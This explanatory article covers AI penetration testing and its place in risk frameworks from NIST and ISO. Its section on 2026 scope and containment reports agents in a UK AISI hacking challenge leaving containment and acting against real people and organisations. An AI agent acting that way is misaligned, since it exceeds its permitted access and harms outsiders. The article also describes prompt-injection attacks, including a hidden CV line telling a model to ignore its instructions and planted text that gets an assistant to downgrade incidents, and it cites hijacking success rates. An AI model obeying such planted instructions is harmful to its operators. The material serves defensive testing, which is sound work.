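# AI penetration testing as a requirement of AI risk management

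## What is AI penetration testing, and how did it begin?

AI penetration testing is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether and how an adversary could make it fail. The testers keep to an agreed scope and work from a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what access and knowledge they have, and what they want. The target might be a customer-service chatbot, a face-recognition lock, or a program that reads email and acts on it. The practice comes from computer security, where organisations have hired people to attack their own networks for decades. For most of its short history, few people outside the field had reason to know about it. Lawmakers and standards bodies now include it in their documents under several names, and those documents vary widely in legal force.

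### What the customer gets

Penetration testing began with ordinary computer systems. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as trying to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". According to a 2008 guide to security testing from the US standards agency NIST, a vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw may exist, while a penetration tester exploits the flaw to confirm it. Testers usually look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. The work is slow and requires skill, and it can crash the system the customer wanted to protect.

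*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) applies the same thinking to AI and describes jobs of increasing depth. Suppose a company sells access to a model through an API (an interface that other programs call) but forgot to limit how many queries a customer can send.

In a vulnerability assessment, the assessors list the company's datasets, models and software libraries, compare them with known attacks, and check the settings and access controls, but they don't carry out any attacks. The company receives a list of weaknesses, including the missing query limit, with a risk rating and a suggested fix for each.

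In a penetration test, the testers exploit the gap by sending queries in bulk and building a working copy of the model from the answers. The company then has proof that an outsider could copy its product, and a record of how the testers did it.

A red team is given an objective, such as "steal the model", and may try any route a real attacker would, within legal and ethical limits. It might exploit badly configured storage or make a persuasive phone call to an employee. The team often works covertly, which also tests whether the company's defenders notice. Afterward, the team reconstructs the chain of events in a report, including any missed alarms.

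The shallow job is still needed alongside the deeper ones. Ministry of Testing's page for software testers, *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, compares a penetration test to a financial audit. An outsider checks that the company's process for finding flaws works, but the company still has to do the daily work itself. Harguess and Ward note that testers usually attack a replica or staging copy to avoid corrupting the live model, so how well the findings apply to that model depends on how closely the copy matches it.

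The term "red team" means something different when applied to AI. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* describes people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. AI red teaming usually means a broader search for harmful or unsafe behaviour, whether or not a malicious attacker is involved. Practitioners also disagree about what the term means. In the interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described the job as simulating attacks to find technical risks. A risk management expert described it as checking in advance that the AI won't produce harmful content, and another participant's team worked through an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. A customer who orders "a red team" without specifying the work could receive any of these.

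### Testing an AI system, and testing with one

"AI pentesting" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean attacking an AI system, or attacking any system, such as a payroll server, with the help of AI tools. A clearer name for the latter is AI-enabled penetration testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists "AI-enhanced red teaming" among the newer methods of ordinary cybersecurity, next to tests of industrial control systems, and discusses the red teaming of AI separately.

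A product can also use AI to test AI systems. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations on Microsoft's AI Red Team, said in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the company had put many of the team's methods into an automated "AI Red Teaming Agent" for customers to run against their own AI systems. But the distinction between testing AI and testing with AI matters for anyone with an obligation to meet, because a company that needs evidence about its chatbot won't get it from an AI-driven attack on its office network.

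### Attacking a learned model

A recruiter's software instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works if the model's output follows the hidden line. The candidate can carry it out by submitting a CV as requested, without stealing a password or breaking into any system.

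The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, an NCSC technical director. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input, directly or inside a document it reads, so that the model acts against its operator's intent.

Web security already had a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which part is data, so that the database never runs the data. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability, and tells them to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains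 after every safeguard and that somebody has to accept. If they can't accept it, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

Other learned models have similar problems. Slight changes to an image can make a vision system misclassify it. Carefully chosen queries can extract pieces of a model's training data, and an attacker who can add examples to that data can change the model's behavior before deployment. A firewall is not much help against these attacks because they can use channels the system needs in order to function.

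Harguess and Ward point out that attacks on AI systems often don't simply succeed or fail. Cutting an object detector's accuracy from 90% to 40% is clearly a success, but the significance of a ten-point drop depends on whether the detector counts shoppers or spots pedestrians. The same attack can also fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a failure they defined beforehand.

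Flaws in AI systems are also harder to fix than those in conventional software. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe that a small code change often fixes a conventional vulnerability. By contrast, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool image classifiers, for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. They concede that conventional computing also has a few problems that cannot be fixed. Examples include Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the internet's routing protocol, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace.

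### A niche between two trades

Majumdar and colleagues trace the term "red team" to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They date its use in computer security to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency assigned teams to attack classified systems.

Attacks on learned models developed separately, in universities. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), academics had been warning about them since 2004. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published attacks that poisoned the training data of support vector machines, an early type of classifier. Many papers on adversarial examples followed.

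Industry was slow to take this up. Microsoft surveyed 28 organizations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts generally saw the risk as futuristic. The sample was small and Microsoft sells security products, but the respondents included Fortune 500 firms and governments, which one would expect to be better prepared than most. Microsoft already had an internal team that routinely assessed its critical machine-learning systems, an early example of what companies now call an AI red team.

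In the same October 2020 post, Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of known attack techniques that it built with MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE lists Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA and Airbus among the other partners. The partners copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new scheme. They included only attacks that they had vetted as effective against production systems. Microsoft had learned from experience that attackers combined adversarial machine learning with familiar techniques such as phishing. The matrix grew into MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that testers still consult.

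Two years later, on 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text into French. The text said to ignore that order and output "Haha pwned!!" GPT-3 did so, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that something like parameterised queries might solve it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By then members of the public were making a recruitment startup's Twitter bot reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

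Academics writing for other academics did most of this work, along with a few in-house teams at large technology companies that tested their employers' products. They produced papers, a shared catalogue and some internal fixes, but there was no established service that an ordinary company could order and compare with a competing one. Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. All of the AI papers, and none of the conventional ones, described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported the preliminary agreement with the system's owner, the scanning or the vulnerability analysis that professional testers treat as routine. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since clients seldom publish their test reports, but in 2025 Harguess and Ward, who work at a security firm, still described a field with few experienced practitioners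 and few standard methods.

Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew about red teaming. Less than a year later, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted a mass public event on it.

### Is it a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. A chatbot or a self-driving car is one or more models wrapped in many layers of conventional software, and they argue that an attacker will target the weakest point, whether it is in a model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the models or only the software therefore doesn't imitate a real attacker.

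They also argue that cybersecurity already has what AI testers lack: rules of engagement that set the scope and protect both parties, mature tools, and procedures for telling everyone affected about a flaw. To show what can happen without such procedures, they cite a technique for extracting training data from language models. Its discoverers told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, so they could plausibly adapt to AI too.

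A milder version of the opposing view holds that AI differs enough from software to need its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure in a period of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, because adversaries take the easiest route through either.

That is a good reply when there is an adversary, but the stronger version of the objection concerns harms that involve none. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that the usual framing sidelines systemic harms, such as models that reinforce racial stereotypes or marginalise dialects. A model can serve speakers of a dialect badly without anyone attacking it. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams involved before anyone builds the system, to ask whether the problem needs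 AI at all. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as covering a system's entire "harm surface", but admits that the field lacks a coherent theory.

Sinha and colleagues allow for some of this. They advise teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists where social harms are in scope, and they acknowledge that a misaligned system, one that acts against its developers' intentions, would itself be in the attacker's role. Treating such work as a branch of cybersecurity stretches the field a good deal. Their argument seems right for AI penetration testing, which by definition has a threat model, but overextended for AI red teaming as a whole. The two sides also agree on more than they appear to. Majumdar and colleagues, too, want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience, and both papers criticize current practice for focusing on the model and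 ignoring the system around it.

The dispute matters in practice when a rule requires "red teaming" without defining it, because a company could then comply by checking for offensive output and never simulating an attacker.

### From guidance to law

Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran the NCSC, told Microsoft Research about a visit from British telecoms companies in around 2018. They cooperated well with the government but wanted the relationship put on a legal footing. In Martin's paraphrase, they said the government was "just asking us nicely to do expensive things". A security chief who wants money for testing has to tell the board whether the company must do it and whether its competitors are doing it too, and the board tends to provide the money if both answers are yes.

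A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. A voluntary framework offers a structured way to manage risk, but its publisher does not penalise companies that ignore it. NIST's cybersecurity framework is a popular American example.

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed and published. One example is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

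NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes a control that calls for penetration testing but lets each organisation decide how often to test and which systems to cover. One company could test everything each quarter and another could test a single server every three years, and both could truthfully report that they apply the control.

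A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal to support a particular law. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do so, because a company that chooses another route has to show for itself that the route is good enough.

Certification confirms that a person, a product or a management system meets a standard. It matters which of these is certified, because certifying a management system does not prove that any particular model withstood an attack.

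Accreditation attests that an organisation is competent to test or to certify others. The NCSC's CHECK scheme offers something similar, called assurance, for companies that test the systems of British public bodies and critical infrastructure. The *CHECK buyers guide* explains that an assured company has satisfied the NCSC about its testers' technical competence, its adherence to the agency's method, and its financial and security status. This assurance covers the testing company, not the system it will test.

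## How is an AI system penetration tested, and what counts as a finding?

The NCSC can vouch for a testing company, but the company and its customer must still agree on what to attack and what would count as success. Suppose the customer runs an assistant that triages security alerts. It reads each alert, looks up related web pages and past incidents, writes a summary, recommends a severity level and can update the ticket. It also influences which incidents human analysts look at first. An intruder might get the assistant to treat a real break-in as a false alarm by leaving a line of text in a file name or on a web page that it will read.

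*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) uses this example to show how an attacker could penetrate a system without breaking into anything. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no test results, but a penetration tester would recognise most of the procedure.

### Scope and objectives

A conventional scope lists the machines, accounts and network addresses that the testers may attack. For an AI system, it also has to list the behaviour they may try to provoke. It should specify whether they may plant text in web pages that the assistant reads, create fake tickets, or add bad examples to a test copy of the training data. It should also specify whether, if they persuade the assistant to do something harmful, they may let it go ahead. Testers authorised to attack only the servers will spend their time on those instead of on the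 assistant's behaviour. The rules of engagement also name emergency contacts and the conditions for stopping.

Containment needs more care than usual, because some AI systems can act on their own. On 28 July 2026, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. They had run the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. The institute was measuring the agents' hacking ability rather than attacking them, but a tester who hijacks an agent with a working email account faces the same danger.

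The customer then states what must remain true of the system under attack. Each requirement has to be specific enough to test, like "No high-severity incident may be downgraded or closed without an analyst's confirmation." A requirement such as "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague, because nobody could say whether a test had disproved it.

### A definition of penetration

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define penetration as feasibly inducing AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective of this kind under an explicit threat model. AI-governed behaviour is anything that a learned model materially shapes, such as a classification, a summary or a command to another program.

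This excludes many common complaints about AI. If the assistant misjudges an alert with no help from an attacker, that is a quality problem the customer should fix, not a finding. Getting the assistant to write a rude limerick is a finding only if it defeats one of the agreed objectives. An attack that requires editing the model's internal parameters doesn't count if the threat model assumes an outsider with no login.

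The definition still seems too broad, because it counts lying about income on a loan application as penetration if the bank scores applications with a model. The applicant uses a feasible method to induce a decision by the model, and the bank fails in its objective of lending to people who can repay. Yet a human clerk reading the same form might have approved the same loan. Search engine optimisation would also count if the search company's objective is to rank the most useful pages first. One way to narrow the definition would be to count only attacks that exploit a weakness in how the system handles its input, as the hidden line in a CV does, and exclude lies that anybody might have believed.

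The definition is also too narrow in one place, because a thief who uses a leaked password to copy the database behind the assistant hasn't induced any AI-governed behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that their definition still covers conventional break-ins, but the wording doesn't obviously support them. Neither problem does much harm in a contracted test, where the two parties write down the objectives and the attacker in advance and can add the database to the list. A lawmaker who borrowed the definition would have more trouble, because the findings depend so much on what the system's owner calls an objective, and an owner who writes down very few objectives will have very few findings.

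### Who the attacker is, and where they can act

In the alert example, the attacker is an outsider who has no login, can't see the assistant's instructions and can't change the model. They can still get text to the assistant, because attackers write a lot of what a security team's software reads, including email headers, file names, web addresses and the commands that malware runs.

Test designers also choose how much the testers know. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which participants could read the whole conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. A real attacker would have to discover or guess much of this, so the extra knowledge saves time on reconnaissance but raises the measured success rate. The competition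 also restricted participants to one planted text and one turn by the agent, so its results provide little evidence about attackers who can adapt over a longer exchange.

Once the attacker is settled, the testers map every place where that attacker could influence the system. Some of these places are conventional, including the assistant's programming interfaces, passwords and service accounts, cloud storage, and third-party software libraries. The testers look for an exposed interface or an account with too many privileges, as they would in any other application. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, notes that authentication, rate limits and input checks around a model are still deterministic (the same input gives the same result), so ordinary tests work on them. This concession is more credible because NVISO sells AI testing and has an interest in stressing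 what is new about it.

The rest of the map concerns the learned model and what it is allowed to do.

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the alert assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training examples or reference documents | It learns to regard one group's tools as harmless |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | It scores malicious activity as routine |
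| Extraction | Sends queries and studies the answers | It gives away past incidents, or enough about the model to copy it |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text that the model reads | It recommends closing a serious incident |
| Tool misuse | Steers the model's use of tools it has permission to use | It closes the ticket itself, from a valid account |

The last row shows what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Access controls don't stop this because the assistant has permission to close tickets.

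Attackers can also combine software flaws with attacks on the AI itself. OpenAI said that work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities affecting its agent systems, CyberScoop reported. The company's engineers at first considered the flaws useless because existing safeguards seemed to prevent anyone from exploiting them, and a team that tested only the software might well have filed both as harmless. But researchers then found a way to combine the flaws with a known AI hijacking technique, which could have let an attacker remotely control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

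### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before attacking, the testers turn each objective into events they can observe. For the alert assistant, a run counts as a failure if the planted text leads the assistant to rate a serious incident too low for an analyst to see it, omit evidence of the break-in from its summary, or recommend closing the ticket, but not if it only makes the wording clumsy. Without these criteria, testers could read through a few hundred transcripts afterwards, find something odd in one and report it as a vulnerability.

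The criterion for a successful attack can change the result substantially. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its published attack success rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the conditions on the reply. A customer who cares about whether a file was stolen, and not whether the agent told the user, would want the higher number.

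Testers also have to apply the criterion to every run, and they often use a second language model as the judge, which makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs would report about six successful attacks in 300 runs of a system that never failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the criterion that testers care about from the often highly imperfect judge that stands in for it. When the judge reports few successes, a person can read all of them, but this won't recover any that the judge missed.

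### Running the attacks and counting the successes

The testers first run the assistant on a serious alert with no planted text, to confirm that it escalates the incident to an analyst. Then they add the text and run the same alert again, repeating the test many times because the result can vary. For each run they record the versions of the model and its instructions, the documents the assistant retrieved, its settings and permissions, what it wrote, and what happened to the ticket.

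Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and the assistant wrongly downgrades the incident in six. (All the numbers given here for the alert assistant are invented.) If the assistant had also downgraded three of 300 alerts with no planted text, the six would be weak evidence that the attack had any effect. Suppose instead that it escalated every clean alert.

Six successes in 300 attempts is an attack success rate of 2%. Another 300 attempts would probably give a slightly different rate, so the testers also report a 95% interval, which runs from about 0.9% to 4.3% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). Roughly, these are the underlying rates reasonably consistent with six successes.

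Two per cent may sound tolerable, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, it has a 98% chance of failure, and the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

So the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Across the interval for the rate, that chance ranges from a little over a third to almost nine in ten. Readers of a report that gives only "2%" have to work this out themselves.

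The calculation also ignores the consequences of failed attempts. In this example, every failure puts a serious incident in front of a human analyst, so an intruder who needs 50 attempts may have set off dozens of alarms by then. With a public chatbot, a stranger can often keep trying with almost no consequences. The threat model should include the number of attempts, along with the attacker's access and knowledge.

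### Why attempts are rarely independent

The 64% assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same mix of attacks as the testers did. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of 30 different texts, each tried ten times. The six successes could come from six texts that worked once each, or from a single text that worked six times while the other 29 never worked. Both give 2%, but in the second case an attacker who finds the working text has an 84% chance of success within two tries, while one who keeps repeating another text may never succeed. The interval is also misleading, because it treats the 300 attempts as independent when the testers tried only 30 different texts.

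*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* is a January 2025 US government evaluation from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which simulated agents handle office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task from its user and hides a malicious instruction in the data the agent must read. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

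The strongest of the framework's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The evaluators then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others they had held back, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including travel and banking, although they were written for office tasks. The model and its safeguards were the same in both measurements, so a customer who had received only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated its exposure to a determined attacker.

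The evaluators also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with a single attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The shortfall suggests that some attacks had little or no chance on some tasks, however often the evaluators repeated them. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. The owner can learn little about the risk of either a harmless email or a ransom demand from an average that combines them.

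So the simple formula can overstate what an attacker gains by repeating an attack that doesn't work. It can also understate what real attackers gain by learning which attacks fail and building on the ones that succeed.

### What later tests found

Those 2025 figures are out of date, since they describe a model from 2024. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, covers 13 newer models and draws on the Gray Swan competition, whose data CAISI helped to analyse. The 464 participants made about 272,000 hijacking attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

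The 81% and the competition's single-digit rates measure different things. The 81% describes the best attack that a small expert team could find, while the competition's rates count everything that hundreds of people tried, including their first clumsy efforts. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 also depends heavily on what is counted. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against it, yet they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. When the organisers later tested it with 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 2.5% of them worked. The 35% is probably the most useful figure for an owner who wants to know whether a determined attacker will eventually get in.

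Chouldechova and colleagues find that published AI red-teaming research compares attack success rates that were measured differently, as when one team gives each attack a single chance and another counts the best of many. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In their view, two success rates can be compared only if they measure quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its quantity accurately. If two testing firms each report a 2% success rate for competing products, they may have attacked them so differently that a buyer can't tell from the rates which product is safer.

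The competition also shows attackers learning from one another's successes and their own. Successes against several models climbed faster at certain points, probably when participants found a strategy that worked and reused it. In the later collection, one person made 63 nearly identical successful attacks from a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The organisers had removed exact duplicates, but a text with one word changed still counted as new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times over. The number of successful attacks can therefore overstate what a red team has found, so a useful report groups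 them by technique and gives the number of separate techniques.

Official methods are still developing. CAISI (2026) asked the public in January 2026 how to measure the security of AI agents. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators of language models should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, which would at least make assumptions such as independence explicit. The competition has become a regular event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

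### The report and the retest

A good finding shows the system's owner who could cause the problem and what would follow from it. For example, it might state that an outsider with no login can plant text in a web page that the assistant consults, and that in six of 300 attempts this led the assistant to downgrade a serious incident, so that no analyst saw it. "The assistant hallucinated" is a poor finding because it includes neither detail. The report also gives the test conditions, the records of each run, the likely consequences and a suggested remedy. The records should let somebody else repeat the attack, though the result may differ. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

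Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest sorting results by how much the testers have shown. A penetration is confirmed when a feasible attack violates an objective consistently enough to support the claim. The result is conditional if the attack works only under particular settings or permissions. If an attacker can influence the system without violating any objective, closer monitoring may be justified. Errors not caused by an attacker go to the people responsible for quality. If the testers find nothing, they have shown only that the attacks they tried failed under the test's assumptions.

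It is still unsettled how much repetition is enough. The paper treats a low attack success rate as serious in a system with great authority, but calls for more evidence in a trivial system. That is sensible, but two competent testers could still grade the same six failures differently, and the paper acknowledges that existing scoring systems for software vulnerabilities don't fit the problem. The system's owner must then decide what to do about the finding and enter it in a risk register.

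A single patch rarely fixes this kind of problem. The owner of the alert assistant could filter the planted phrase, but the next attacker will word it differently. Better options are to require an analyst's confirmation before any downgrade or to check the assistant's summary against the alert's original fields. Planted text could still mislead the model, but either measure would make this less useful to the attacker. However, an analyst who sees only the assistant's summary may confirm the mistake.

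Suppose the owner makes these changes and the testers run another 300 attempts, none of which succeeds. If the success rate were still 2%, this would happen only about once in 430 tests, so the fix has almost certainly reduced the success rate of these attacks. But the result doesn't show that the rate is now zero, because at a true rate of 1% the testers would still see no successes about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, they can rule out only rates above about 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 50 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through. To show by the same standard that this chance is below 5%, the testers would need around 2,900 attempts in a row without a success.

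Even 2,900 would prove little if they were all variations on the original six, because the owner has just built defences against those. The jump from 11% to 81% shows how much a new set of attacks can change the result. NVISO describes a chatbot team that had tested against known tricks for making the bot reveal its instructions. Two days after launch, a user succeeded with a variation that the automated tests didn't include. A retest therefore needs to repeat the old attacks, to check that the fix works, and to include new attempts by people who know about the fix and try to get around it.

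An AI system still needs retesting after a fix passes, because its behaviour can change while the application's code stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that this can happen when the model's supplier releases a new version, or when somebody edits the instructions or updates the documents that the system consults. Zhou recommends regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of checks after each change. For the alert assistant, that set would include the six attacks that once worked. A change of model or a new tool permission would also be a good reason to bring the testers back.

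## Where does a test fit in an AI risk management framework?

The owner of the alert assistant has a report describing six successful attacks in 300 attempts. The company must decide whether to accept that result, pay to improve it or switch the assistant off. This is a risk management decision, which the testers can't make. Several risk management frameworks now cover AI. A penetration test would fit somewhere in all of them, but very few documents call for one by name.

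### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results and finding the money and staff to do it. NIST expects organisations to repeat the cycle for as long as the system is in use.

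Each function has numbered outcomes. A penetration test most obviously serves Measure 2.7, under which the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. *MEASURE-2.7*, an annotated copy of the outcome on the compliance site myctrl.tools, lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. The test can also help with several other outcomes.

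| Outcome | What the organisation should do | What the alert assistant's test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Decide and record its risk tolerance | Nothing, but the owner needs this to judge the results |
| Measure 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers | The testers, if they didn't build the assistant |
| Measure 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions like those of real use | Runs with the real tools and permissions |
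| Measure 2.6 | Show that the residual risk is within its tolerance | Success rates before and after the fix |
| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | The findings and the record of each run |
| Manage 1.4 | Document the residual risk to buyers and end users | The attacks that still work, and those nobody tried |

The independence outcome is weaker than it may look, because an engineer from a neighbouring team would satisfy it. The terms "penetration test" and "red team" don't appear in the Core. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, says its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and lets organisations pick the outcomes they want, though they should document any risk they choose not to measure. A company could therefore decide against a penetration test, write down why, and still truthfully say it uses the framework. NIST is now revising the framework, so the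 numbering and wording may change.

A profile applies the framework to one technology or setting. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI comes closer to describing an AI penetration test. Its suggested actions, as listed by myctrl.tools, include regularly evaluating how people might get around a system's safety measures. Under security and resilience, NIST also suggests AI red teaming to assess how well a system withstands attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. Red teaming with an agreed attacker and objectives would be an AI penetration test. But these actions are only suggestions, and the profile leaves the organisation to choose the attacker and objectives.

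### The control that names penetration testing

NIST's much older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, does use the term, in control CA-8. The control lets each organisation choose the schedule and the systems to test. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* reproduces NIST's guidance that testers should have expertise in "network, operating system, and/or application level security". The guidance doesn't include knowledge of machine learning, so a team could satisfy CA-8 by testing the alert assistant's servers without sending the model any hostile prompts.

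NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines three starting sets of security controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact, and CA-8 is only in the high-impact set. US federal agencies have to start from the set that matches each system, and private companies can choose to.

Security vendors tend to leave out this condition. UpGuard's *CA-8* says the control "requires your organization to conduct penetration testing", although the same page lists only the high baseline. That is fair for an agency with a high-impact system or a supplier whose contract imposes that baseline, but wrong for a company in neither position. BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Requirements for NIST SP 800-53* says NIST "prescribed" an independent testing team and red-team exercises as additions to CA-8. In the copy at Open Security Architecture, the high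 baseline includes the independent team, but no baseline includes the red-team exercises.

NIST may soon extend the control to more systems. It is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, for five uses of AI. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed including CA-8 and a related control under which the system's developer does the penetration testing. One of the outline's two example systems screens job applicants' CVs. The outline assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, which doesn't include CA-8. If NIST keeps the proposal, it will recommend penetration testing for moderate-impact AI systems, which it doesn't do for ordinary systems at that level.

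That would be a significant change, but it is some way off. NIST planned to publish the first overlay for comment by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the January outline and an earlier concept paper. (The title follows a September executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then, NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. The attacks in the outline may also need updating, because they come from a 2025 list and NIST (2026) issued a draft replacement in November that concentrates on agents.

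A separate NIST project applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now called, was still at the "Reviewing Comments" stage in November. *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, suggests that regulators may come to use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence, though the profile is still unfinished.

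### What an ISO auditor can ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The standard doesn't explicitly require a penetration test. Software Secured, which sells penetration tests and would have good reason to quote such a requirement if one existed, acknowledges this in the opening line of its guide "AI Security and Pentesting Requirements".

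An auditor may still want to see a test. Under the standard, the company assesses its AI risks and chooses safeguards, using the 38 reference controls in Annex A. It records which controls apply, and why, in a Statement of Applicability. Control A.6.2.4 concerns verification and validation, meaning evidence that the system meets the requirements the company set for it. If the company has written that an analyst must confirm any downgrade of a serious incident, the auditor can ask how the company knows that the assistant follows this rule.

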